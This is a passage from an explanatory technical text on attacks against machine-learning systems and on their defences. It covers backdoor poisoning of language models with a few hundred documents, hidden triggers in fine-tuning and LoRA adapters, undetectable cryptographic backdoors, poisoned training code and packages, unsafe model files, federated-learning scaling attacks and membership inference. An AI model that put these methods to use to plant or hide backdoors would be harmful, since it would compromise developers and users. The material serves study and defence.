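A backdoor is harder to spot when its trigger is faint or when few training examples are poisoned. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) worked out how much stronger the trigger must be when an attacker poisons fewer examples.

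In their model each input is a list of numbers, and the inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, moves those points a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction and gives them the other class's label. The distance $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger. (Because $\pi$ is a share of one class out of two equal ones, the poison fraction of the whole training set is half of $\pi$.) The classifier is a single neuron:

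$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(u\cdot x)^2+c$$

With $\beta$ fixed at zero, the neuron's decision boundary can only be straight. This represents a network that keeps the internal features it had before training and adjusts only how it weighs them. The poison tilts $w$ by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along the direction of this tilt, so the tilt pushes it towards the attacker's class by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$.

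If training can also adjust $\beta$, and $u$ points along the trigger, the neuron has learned a feature. The poison now gives $\beta$ a value proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared term multiplies that by $\alpha^2$ again, so the push is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the push constant while using less poison, the attacker needs

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(fixed features)},\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(learned features)}$$

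With 100 times less poison, the trigger must be $100^{1/2}=10$ times stronger in the first case and $100^{1/4}\approx 3.2$ times stronger in the second.

Their formulas for small $\pi$ also give absolute values. The table below is for two classes that an honest model separates with 93% accuracy and an attacker who wants 90% success. It gives the trigger's size in standard deviations, a measure of the data's spread.

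| Share of one class poisoned | Trigger strength, fixed features | Trigger strength, learned features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case, because the loss is proportional to $\pi^2$. Both kinds of model have the same ceiling on the attack success rate, about 98.5% in this example, but the attacker can approach it with a weaker trigger when the model learns features. Seddik and Seddik conclude that an auditor who assumes fixed features will underestimate how easily an attacker could have hidden a backdoor.

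#### How far the theory reaches

This analysis is heavily simplified. The classifier is one neuron, the data are Gaussian (bell-shaped clouds), and the calculation treats the training set as infinite. Seddik and Seddik also set $u$ by hand, which seems reasonable because when they let training choose it in a separate check, its overlap with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum.

They tested the laws on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. For the main comparison, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to each pair and trained on 10,000 points drawn from it instead of on the images. With between 1% and 36% of one class poisoned, the measured exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2. With 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack on the digits succeeded 97% of the time against learned features and 15% of the time against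 fixed ones.

They also trained an ordinary network in both ways, and a weaker trigger worked at every poison fraction when the network learned its features. This supports the direction of the effect beyond the single neuron. The exact exponents are still an extrapolation at fractions far below 1%, where attacks on large language models would take place.

### The 250-document study

Before 2025, researchers who poisoned the web text used to train language models generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Under that assumption, attacking a larger model takes more poisoned text, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

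Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per weight, or 12 billion to 260 billion tokens in total. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

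Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big)$$

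where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model.

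"Near-constant" is accurate because the models did not respond identically. In Anthropic's published curves for 250 documents, the smallest model responded latest and had the smallest rise, about 240, while the three larger models ended between roughly 400 and 520. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly coincide.

#### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The gateway example suggests that ordinary text may hardly touch the weights that detect the trigger, so adding more of it would do little to weaken them.

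Souly and colleagues got a consistent result in a second set of experiments, in which they trained a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned training examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on.

The attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same batch. They suspect the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples. Similarly, in the gateway example, averaging all eight files into one step would lower the weight by only 0.475, and the gateway would still block the attacker's file.

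Seddik and Seddik present their theory as an explanation of why a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned examples, but their formulas do not fully support this. If the trigger keeps the same strength, both of their laws require a constant *fraction* of poisoned data, so ten times more clean data would need ten times more poisoned examples. Learned features lower the required fraction, but the number of poisoned examples still has to grow in proportion to the clean data. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and found no such growth. Model size may explain the difference, since larger models learn from fewer examples and the single neuron in the theory has no size to vary.

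#### Clean training afterwards

Souly and colleagues tested whether further training on clean text would remove the language-switching backdoor, but did not test this for the gibberish one. They started with models that switched language almost every time the trigger appeared, then trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps.

The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training. The researchers tried only three mixtures and drew no rule from the results. One backdoor initially faded faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The decline shows a limit of the single-weight example. In a large network, clean text can disturb a trigger detector because the detector shares weights with everything else the network does.

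#### Poison in the later stages of training

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, the example answers that developers use after the main training. Their attack taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) ran related fine-tuning experiments on models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights and found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, largely independent of dataset size.

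This is evidence that a small, fixed number of examples can plant a harmful behaviour as well as a harmless one. But an attacker has to get those examples into a dataset that the developer assembled deliberately, which is a different problem from posting text on the web.

#### What remains open

The finding that 250 documents can corrupt a language model may not generalise to larger models or more harmful behaviours. The experiments on web text used models with at most 13 billion weights, trained on at most 40 tokens per weight, and tested only two behaviours, both of which do little damage. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules than to make it produce gibberish. Earlier results are also mixed on whether backdoors persist through safety training, and Souly and colleagues did not test this for backdoors planted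 in web text.

The training runs also included no step to detect the poisoned data. Long strings of random tokens look nothing like normal writing, so a developer's filters might remove them. Fluent text containing a trigger would be harder to detect.

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any page into the training set, not the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer. The earlier estimate for comment sections also suggests that getting a page in is hard. But the findings do mean that if an attacker manages to place a few hundred documents, a developer cannot count on billions of clean ones to dilute them.

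Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must commit to an attack first and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. This advantage helps only if the defender has a method that finds backdoors.

### Finding and removing backdoors

#### Three methods

Spectral signatures is a method for finding poisoned training examples. The defender trains the network, runs every training file through it and records the last hidden layer's output, $g(x)$. For each label, the defender finds the average $\bar g$ and the direction $v$ in which the files differ most, and then scores each file:

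$$s(x)=\big((g(x)-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the network has built a strong detector for "heron-41", the poisoned files among those labelled "safe" should lie far out in one direction and get high scores. The defender deletes the highest-scoring files and retrains the network. This method requires the training data, which a company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't have.

A defender who has only the model and some clean inputs can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of this kind, takes each possible answer $y_t$ in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that answer to every input:

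$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ selects which pixels to replace, $p$ holds the replacement pixels, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term penalises large patches. In a network without a backdoor, every answer should need a fairly large patch. If a few pixels are enough for "speed limit" while every other answer needs half the image, the defender has probably found a backdoor and an approximation of its trigger. The search assumes a small, fixed patch, but attackers can also blend a pattern faintly across the whole image or vary the trigger from one input to the next.

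The third method is fine-tuning, or training the suspect model further on clean data to try to remove its response to the trigger. This can fail if the retraining leaves the layers that detect the trigger unchanged, as happened with the Swedish signs. In a more elaborate version, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on a small clean dataset, then trains the original so that its internal layers respond to the same parts of each input as the copy's do.

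#### How well they work

Many papers report excellent results for such defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) read 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2025 to examine how researchers had arrived at these results. The title of their paper, *SoK*, is short for "systematisation of knowledge", the usual name in computer security for a structured review.

Researchers had evaluated over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image collections, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. Most papers used visible triggers and wrong labels, much as BadNets had in 2017. About 58% considered an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defence, and roughly 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

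Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences and five attacks. The table gives averages for three of the defences on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with 1% of the training set poisoned. MetaSift screens the data before training.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% |
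| MetaSift | 22.7% | 12.3% |

By these figures, NAD is the best of the three, and MetaSift is useless because it ruins the model. On ImageNet-1K, however, MetaSift kept clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% and cut the attack success rate to 1% or less, while NAD severely damaged the model's accuracy. None of the other defences worked well on ImageNet-1K, so a company could not have used the results on small images to choose a defence for large ones.

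The amount of poison also mattered. On CIFAR-100, attacks got past the spectral signatures defence 41.4% of the time with 0.5% poison and 95.3% of the time with 20%. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single good run is weak evidence.

Researchers poisoned ten models and tried to identify them with Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors. The detectors recognised the BadNets attack on several network designs but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves every label correct.

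Many of the defences lowered accuracy even when there was no backdoor to remove. The gateway's owners would have to accept this lower accuracy every day, across all files, to guard against an attack that may never have happened.

The review's experiments cover only images, and Abad and colleagues ran each defence with its default settings, which they say probably underestimates how well several of them work. Careful tuning might help, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success rate to guide the tuning.

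#### Rules around the network

An owner can restrict what the network's output can cause instead of looking for the backdoor. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) tested networks joined to fixed logical rules. In such a system, a network might read a handwritten digit, which a program then adds to a known number. If the known number is 7, no reading of the digit can produce a total of 3, so a backdoor that aims for 3 must fail.

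Across four tasks, the combined systems resisted backdoors better on average than networks alone. They resisted well when the attacker's chosen answer would have broken a rule, but gave little protection against attackers who would accept any wrong answer. The network still learned the trigger, and the rules only limited which answers the trigger could produce. At the gateway, a fixed rule against delivering executable programs would block them whatever the author field contained, but it would not stop a malicious PDF.

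### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better tests may still miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The trainer takes an honest network and adds a part that checks whether the input contains a signature made with the trainer's secret key. If it does, the network gives the answer the trainer chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

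A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to find an input on which the backdoored network and the clean one give different answers. The tester fails because finding one would amount to forging a digital signature, like the one on a bank's software update. Cryptographers have not proved that forgery is infeasible, but much of the internet's security already depends on that assumption.

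Someone who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. In the second construction, even a tester who has all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers models built on a layer of random features, which are much simpler than the networks in common use. For one main type of these models, it assumes that a problem related to high-dimensional lattices is hard to solve.

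Both constructions need a dishonest trainer, so the theorem does not apply to a stranger who uploads poisoned files to the honeypot. The theorem also does not rule out disabling a backdoor without finding it. A signature is valid only for the exact data that the attacker signed, so if the gateway rebuilt every PDF from scratch before scoring it, it would probably destroy any signature hidden inside.

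## Compromised training code, model files and shared training

A company can train a compromised network without knowing it, because much of its training code comes from outside packages. Anyone who can change one of those packages can influence what the network learns without adding files to the training set, or take over the machine that trains it.

### Altered loss code

Every change to a network's weights depends on the loss, so a few extra lines in the code that computes it can redirect a whole training run. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only that code. For each batch, their version first computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$. It then copies inputs from the batch, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's label and computes a second loss $\ell_{m^*}$. The rest of the program trains as usual on the sum

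$$\ell=\alpha_0\,\ell_m+\alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}$$

At the gateway, the code would copy malicious attachments in memory, write "heron-41" into the author field and label the copies safe. The network would learn the trigger as it did from the eight poisoned files. But the 200,000 stored files would not change, so a filter that examined them would find nothing.

The attack is "blind" because the attacker sees neither the data, nor the training run, nor the finished model. That makes it hard to choose the two coefficients. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the network does not learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy suffers. The altered code therefore chooses them during training. It looks for the non-negative values, adding up to 1, that minimise

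$$\big\|\alpha_0\nabla\ell_m+\alpha_1\nabla\ell_{m^*}\big\|^2$$

Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3. The expression becomes $\alpha_0^2+9\alpha_1^2$, which is smallest at $\alpha_0=0.9$ and $\alpha_1=0.1$. The backdoor has the larger gradient and gets the smaller coefficient, so it does not overwhelm the ordinary task.

| Ordinary task | Trigger and its effect | Clean accuracy, without and with the attack | Attack success rate, without and with the attack |
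| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Small pixel pattern: answer "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognise objects (retrained model) | One pixel: answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood": answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |
| Count faces in a photo | One pixel: identify the person | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |

In the film-review test, the attacker doesn't have to change the input, because anyone who mentions the name triggers the backdoor. The last row shows a breach of confidentiality, since a harmless model that counts people becomes a tool for recognising four particular people.

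A reviewer could find this attack by reading the code, which is not possible with a backdoor in the weights. In 2020, however, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automatic tests in three popular code collections checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Those tests may have improved since. The attack's extra calculations also take time and memory. But training times vary so much between machines that an engineer would notice the extra time only with a reliable baseline, and a version of the attack that altered 10% of the batches greatly reduced the overhead.

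*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, ranks code poisoning as the backdoor attack with the most potential victims, because one altered package reaches everybody who trains with it. Attackers can also poison code outside the loss function. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes a compromised augmentation library, the software that produces varied copies of the training examples during training. Such a library could add triggers to the data just before it reaches the network. To check the library's output afterwards, engineers would have to save a new copy of the dataset for every pass through it. For the gateway, 90 passes would mean 18 million files.

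### Batches in a hostile order

Gradient descent also relies on each batch being a random sample of the data, because the order of the data affects the final weights. Suppose a weight starts at zero and feeds a sigmoid output unit, and a malicious file and a safe file each give it an input of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the malicious file raises the weight by 0.25, and the safe file then lowers it by 0.28, leaving −0.03. In the opposite order, the weight ends at +0.03. The later file has slightly more influence because the algorithm computes its slope after the earlier file has moved the weight.

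Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the general case for one pass through $N$ batches with step size $\eta$ as

$$\theta_{N+1}\approx\theta_1-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1)+\eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

$L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$. The first sum is the same in any order. The second sum pairs each batch with the batches before it, so an attacker who controls the order can change it. The second term grows with the square of the step size. In the two-file example, a step size of 1 leaves the weight at ±0.12, four times as far from zero.

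Maximising that term directly would take too much computation. The researchers instead trained a small network of their own on the same batches, ranked the examples by its loss, and fed them to the real network in an order based on that ranking, such as lowest loss to highest. An attacker could do this from the sampling code, the storage software or even the disk.

A network trained without the attack scored 90.5% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker rearranged whole batches, the score fell to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker sorted the individual images into new batches, no network scored above 31%, and each reached its best score in the first pass, while the attacker was still recording the data. After that, the networks scored little better than chance. In another experiment, rearranging the batches in only the tenth pass still left accuracy three percentage points lower at the hundredth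 pass.

The results for reordering whole batches are less robust than they look. In a variant that resampled the data for every pass, reordering batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points. On a collection of news articles, it made almost no difference in either variant. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) also found a modest effect when the attacker chose only a short opening sequence from 60,000 training examples. In all four conditions, accuracy after five passes was lower than with clean training, but the networks kept learning. The damage seems to depend on how long the attacker controls the order.

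Shumailov and colleagues also overstate their result when they say that order alone can plant a backdoor. Their attacker must be able to choose which examples go into a batch, repeating some and leaving others out. The attacker looks for genuine, untriggered images whose combined gradient resembles that of a batch of triggered ones. With full access to the model and a trigger that spanned the picture, this worked on 91% of triggered images, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. Without that access, the best average was 68%, and success varied widely between target classes. With a different trigger, the success rate never exceeded 34%, and about 10% of images would have received the target label anyway.

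### Hijacked packages

The people who hijacked machine-learning packages in 2026 were after passwords and keys. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM lets a program call many companies' language models in the same way, and Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* put its downloads at more than 95 million a month. The malware collected cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. In the second version, it ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM.

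ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported that the attackers apparently got in with credentials stolen through an earlier breach of Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities.

Five weeks later somebody published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. This case is closer to the gateway's problem because engineers use that package to run training itself. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the maintainers told anyone who had installed either version to assume a compromise, replace every key and rebuild the machine. When they last updated the advisory, on 12 May, they were still investigating the cause and gave no number of victims. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the attack to a hijacked publisher account, which the advisory does not confirm.

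LiteLLM's maintainers announced a new release process after the March attack, but on 21 October attackers compromised that one too. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they used stolen access tokens for GitHub, where the developers keep their code, to push and approve the malicious release. They pointed the official release system at a lookalike copy of the code, and the system built, signed and published the result, as Neely (2026) recounts in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*. The release therefore had a genuine signature, which did not show that the code was safe. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, analysed the malware, which again stole credentials and ran when Python started.

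PyPI offered the release from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the maintainers' report. It exposed people who installed LiteLLM in that time without specifying a version, and people who ran certain ready-made server images until 14:20. Customers of the private enterprise registry were not affected. Nobody knows how many machines installed the release. If the gateway's company always installed the newest version and retrained once a day at a random time, it would have had a 7% chance of retraining during those 104 minutes, and if it retrained every hour, it would certainly have done so.

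The next month, attackers hijacked the official package for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. In about half an hour, they published two versions containing login-stealing malware, Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

Stolen credentials can help an attacker corrupt a model. A stolen cloud key may give access to the storage that holds the training set and the finished model file. Malware that runs inside every Python program on a training machine could also change the loss. The reports on these cases describe theft and remote control, while corrupting a model by changing the loss has been shown only in the laboratory.

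### Model files that run code

A company that downloads a trained network avoids the training code, but a malicious model file can run an attacker's code as soon as the company opens it. Weights are only numbers, so a loader that reads nothing else has no code to execute. Restoring a complete model also requires its architecture and sometimes objects that its author defined. Some formats therefore store instructions for rebuilding those objects, which the loader carries out. In Python's pickle format, these instructions can call almost any function on the machine.

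Weights-only formats leave out the instructions, so the user has to get the code for the architecture from somewhere else and trust that source. The best known of these formats is SafeTensors, which Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, released in 2022.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the options in five popular frameworks, the software packages people use to build models. The table shows some of these options.

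| Framework and setting | What the file restores | Can opening it run code from the file? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch, whole model | Architecture and weights | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch, weights only | Weights | The loader restricts what the file can do |
| TensorFlow, SavedModel | Architecture and weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras, safe mode | Architecture and weights | Safe mode is meant to prevent it |
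| XGBoost, standard file | The model, without some training settings | The file holds no executable code |

#### How common the unsafe formats are

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked model file formats on Hugging Face over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories that met this threshold still contained a pickle file, and 21% offered no other format. The pickle-only repositories alone had over 400 million downloads a month. Many of the other repositories with pickle files also offer SafeTensors, so their users can choose the safer format.

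PyTorch now opens pickle files by default with a restricted loader, which refuses any file that calls for functions outside a short list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would refuse. Some package developers respond by switching the restriction off for their users. The developers of flair, a language-processing package, did so, and one flair model has had more than a million downloads.

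#### Scanners and tailored loaders

Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for signs of malicious code. Scanners miss some dangerous files and flag some harmless ones. Digregorio and colleagues give an example in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026). After a flaw in Keras was disclosed in early 2025, one company's scanner on Hugging Face got a rule for it, but other scanners there still failed to flag it weeks later.

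PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single list of permitted functions with a separate one for each package. It analyses the package's source code to find which functions a genuine model from that package needs, and blocks all others when the file opens. They tested it on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for the test. It blocked all 84 malicious models and opened 79.8% of the harmless ones, and it increased loading time by about 2.6%.

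That leaves about 51 harmless models that would not open, and users who need one of them may switch the protection off, as flair's developers did with PyTorch's. Even if the next attackers chose their methods at random from the same mix, the perfect score of 84 out of 84 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still try to misuse the functions PickleBall permits.

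#### Formats with a reputation for safety

Several frameworks restore a complete model from a file that describes it as data, for example in JSON, a plain-text format, and advertise this as secure. Digregorio and colleagues tested that claim in a 2025 study and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them in Keras's safe mode. Each let a file run any code its author wanted. The flaws were in the framework code that acts on the file's description of the model. The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that words such as "safe" in the documentation led them to trust the software more than it deserved.

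Their 2026 paper proposes monitoring what a model does to the computer instead of searching its file. Loading or querying a model normally involves a small, predictable set of requests to the operating system, so an unexpected one, such as opening a network connection, is suspicious. The researchers reported no misses and no false alarms in tests that included 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks. However, they were testing their own tool, and other groups have yet to try to defeat it.

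These checks protect the computer that opens the file. A backdoored network can pass all of them because its weights are ordinary numbers and it makes no unusual requests to the operating system.

### Shared training

Some organisations train one model together because they can't or won't show each other their data. Researchers call this federated learning. Imagine that 100 companies with mail gateways do it. In each round, a central server sends everyone the shared weights $G_t$. Company $i$ trains on its own attachments and sends back its new weights $L_i$, and the server averages the changes:

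$$G_{t+1}=G_t+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(L_i-G_t\big)$$

Participants control what they send. If one of the 100 wants the shared model to become $X$, it multiplies the change it wants by 100 and sends $L=G_t+100\,(X-G_t)$. The server divides by 100, which cancels the scaling:

$$G_{t+1}=X+\frac{1}{100}\sum_{\text{other }99}\big(L_i-G_t\big)$$

The remaining sum is the other participants' changes to the model. Late in training these changes are small and partly cancel out, so the shared model is close to $X$ after a single round.

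In the gateway example, the backdoor needed the trigger weight to fall from 0 to about −3.1. The other companies have no files containing "heron-41", so their changes to this weight are all zero. If the attacker sends −3.1, the average is −0.031 and the backdoor does not work. Scaling the change to −310 brings the average to −3.1, which is enough.

Servers often give more influence to participants with more data. An attacker could therefore overstate how much data it has and get some of the effect of sending an unusually large change, without sending one.

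#### Clipping

The obvious reply is to limit the size of each change. With a limit $C$, the server replaces each change $u_i=L_i-G_t$ with

$$u_i\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{C}{\|u_i\|}\Big)$$

If $C$ is 1 and the attacker changes only the trigger weight, the attacker's change of −310 becomes −1 and the shared weight moves by 0.01. The attacker now needs 310 rounds, or 31 if they had registered ten of the 100 companies.

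Clipping prevents a takeover in a single round, but an attacker can still succeed over many rounds because the other companies' changes to this weight are zero and don't push it back. In a real network, honest training would undo some of the damage. The server could set a smaller clipping limit, but that would slow everyone's learning.

#### Taking the median

A server can also take the median of the updates to each weight instead of the average. For the trigger weight, it would receive 99 zeros and one −310, so the median would be zero. Even 49 attackers could not change that, because the 51 honest participants would still send zeros, and a majority of identical values determines the median.

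That works because the honest companies agree. They will disagree on other weights, since each has different mail. Suppose 90 honest companies send values spaced evenly from −0.89 to +0.89, and ten attackers all send −1. Without the attackers the median would be 0, and with them it is −0.10. Ten attackers would shift an average with a clipping limit of 1 by the same amount. An adaptive attacker would therefore try to build the backdoor out of weights on which honest participants differ, and keep the values it sends within the normal range.

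The median can also discard useful updates from honest companies. If a new kind of malware has reached only one company, that company may be the only one to change the weight that detects it. The server again receives 99 zeros and one large value and ignores the large value, so the other 99 companies learn nothing about the malware. The server may be unable to distinguish this update from one that plants an attacker's trigger.

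A server that could inspect the data might tell them apart, but the companies chose shared training to keep their data private. Some systems also use cryptography so that the server can read only the sum of the changes. The server then can't clip individual changes or find their median unless the designers add more cryptography for that purpose.

### Borrowed base models and adapters

A company that never joins a shared training run still inherits someone else's training if it starts from a published model. The traffic-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues survived retraining in the layers that the user kept. Any other faults in those layers carry over in the same way, whether or not someone planted them.

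A published base model also helps attackers who had no part in making it. The single-image attack of Shafahi and colleagues, for example, depended on knowing the network's weights. If the gateway's company builds on a public model and keeps its early layers frozen, anyone can download those layers and design poisoned training data to exploit them.

Owners of large language models often leave the base untouched and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the most common design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapter changes a table of weights $W$ to

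$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only those. If the publisher of $W$ has given it a backdoor and the company's own examples never contain the trigger, training has little reason to make $BA$ cancel it.

The adapter can also contain its own backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports initial tests in which the attack success rate was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. Each number comes from a single training run, so the true threshold could be less sharp, and the researchers later repeated the test with different random starting points. The threshold is of the same order of magnitude as the one Tan, Huang and Li found for fine-tuning.

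A company that takes its base model from one publisher and its adapter from another has to trust both, and testing the base model alone won't reveal faults in the adapter. If the publisher of a base model discovers a backdoor and replaces the file, the models that other companies have already built from the old file keep the backdoor until their owners find out and train again.

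## Leaks of training data through the finished model

A company's confidential data can leak through a finished model, which may reproduce parts of its training set or reveal that a certain record was in it. The attacker may be an ordinary user and does not need to steal a file or corrupt the training.

### Why networks memorise

Suppose the gateway's company also sells a writing assistant, a language model fine-tuned on its customers' emails. One email ends with a ten-digit phone number. Each token adds $-\ln p$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it. If each digit is one token and the model can only guess among the ten digits, each $p$ is 0.1 and the phone number adds 23.0 to the loss.

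No general rule of English or of business letters predicts those digits, so gradient descent can lower this part of the loss only by making this number more likely after this text. If training raises each $p$ to 0.9, the loss on the number falls to 1.05. Someone who then types the text before the number will get the whole number about 35% of the time. Researchers call this memorisation.

Duplicate records increase the risk of a leak because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction again. Rare records are vulnerable because nothing else in the training set resembles them. The network would predict an ordinary invoice about as well without having trained on it, but it will usually predict a very unusual one well only if it trained on that invoice. An attacker can use this difference to infer whether a record was in the training set.

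### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training set. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the record. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical trial, where knowing that someone took part may reveal their diagnosis.

A crude attack measures the model's loss on a record and classes the record as training data if the loss is low. This often fails because some text is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it. Stronger attacks therefore compare the target model with a reference model that was not trained on the record. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that both models assign a high probability to easy text, so a high probability from the target model alone suggests memorisation.

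Average accuracy is a poor way to judge such attacks. Suppose two attackers each test 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Average accuracy | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 100 | 1 | 55% | 99% |

Attack A is more accurate on average, but its user cannot be confident whether any particular person is a member. The user of attack B can identify 100 members with almost no mistakes. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly flagged) at a fixed, low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged), such as 1% or 0.1%. Attack B has a true-positive rate of 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

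### Do membership tests work on large language models?

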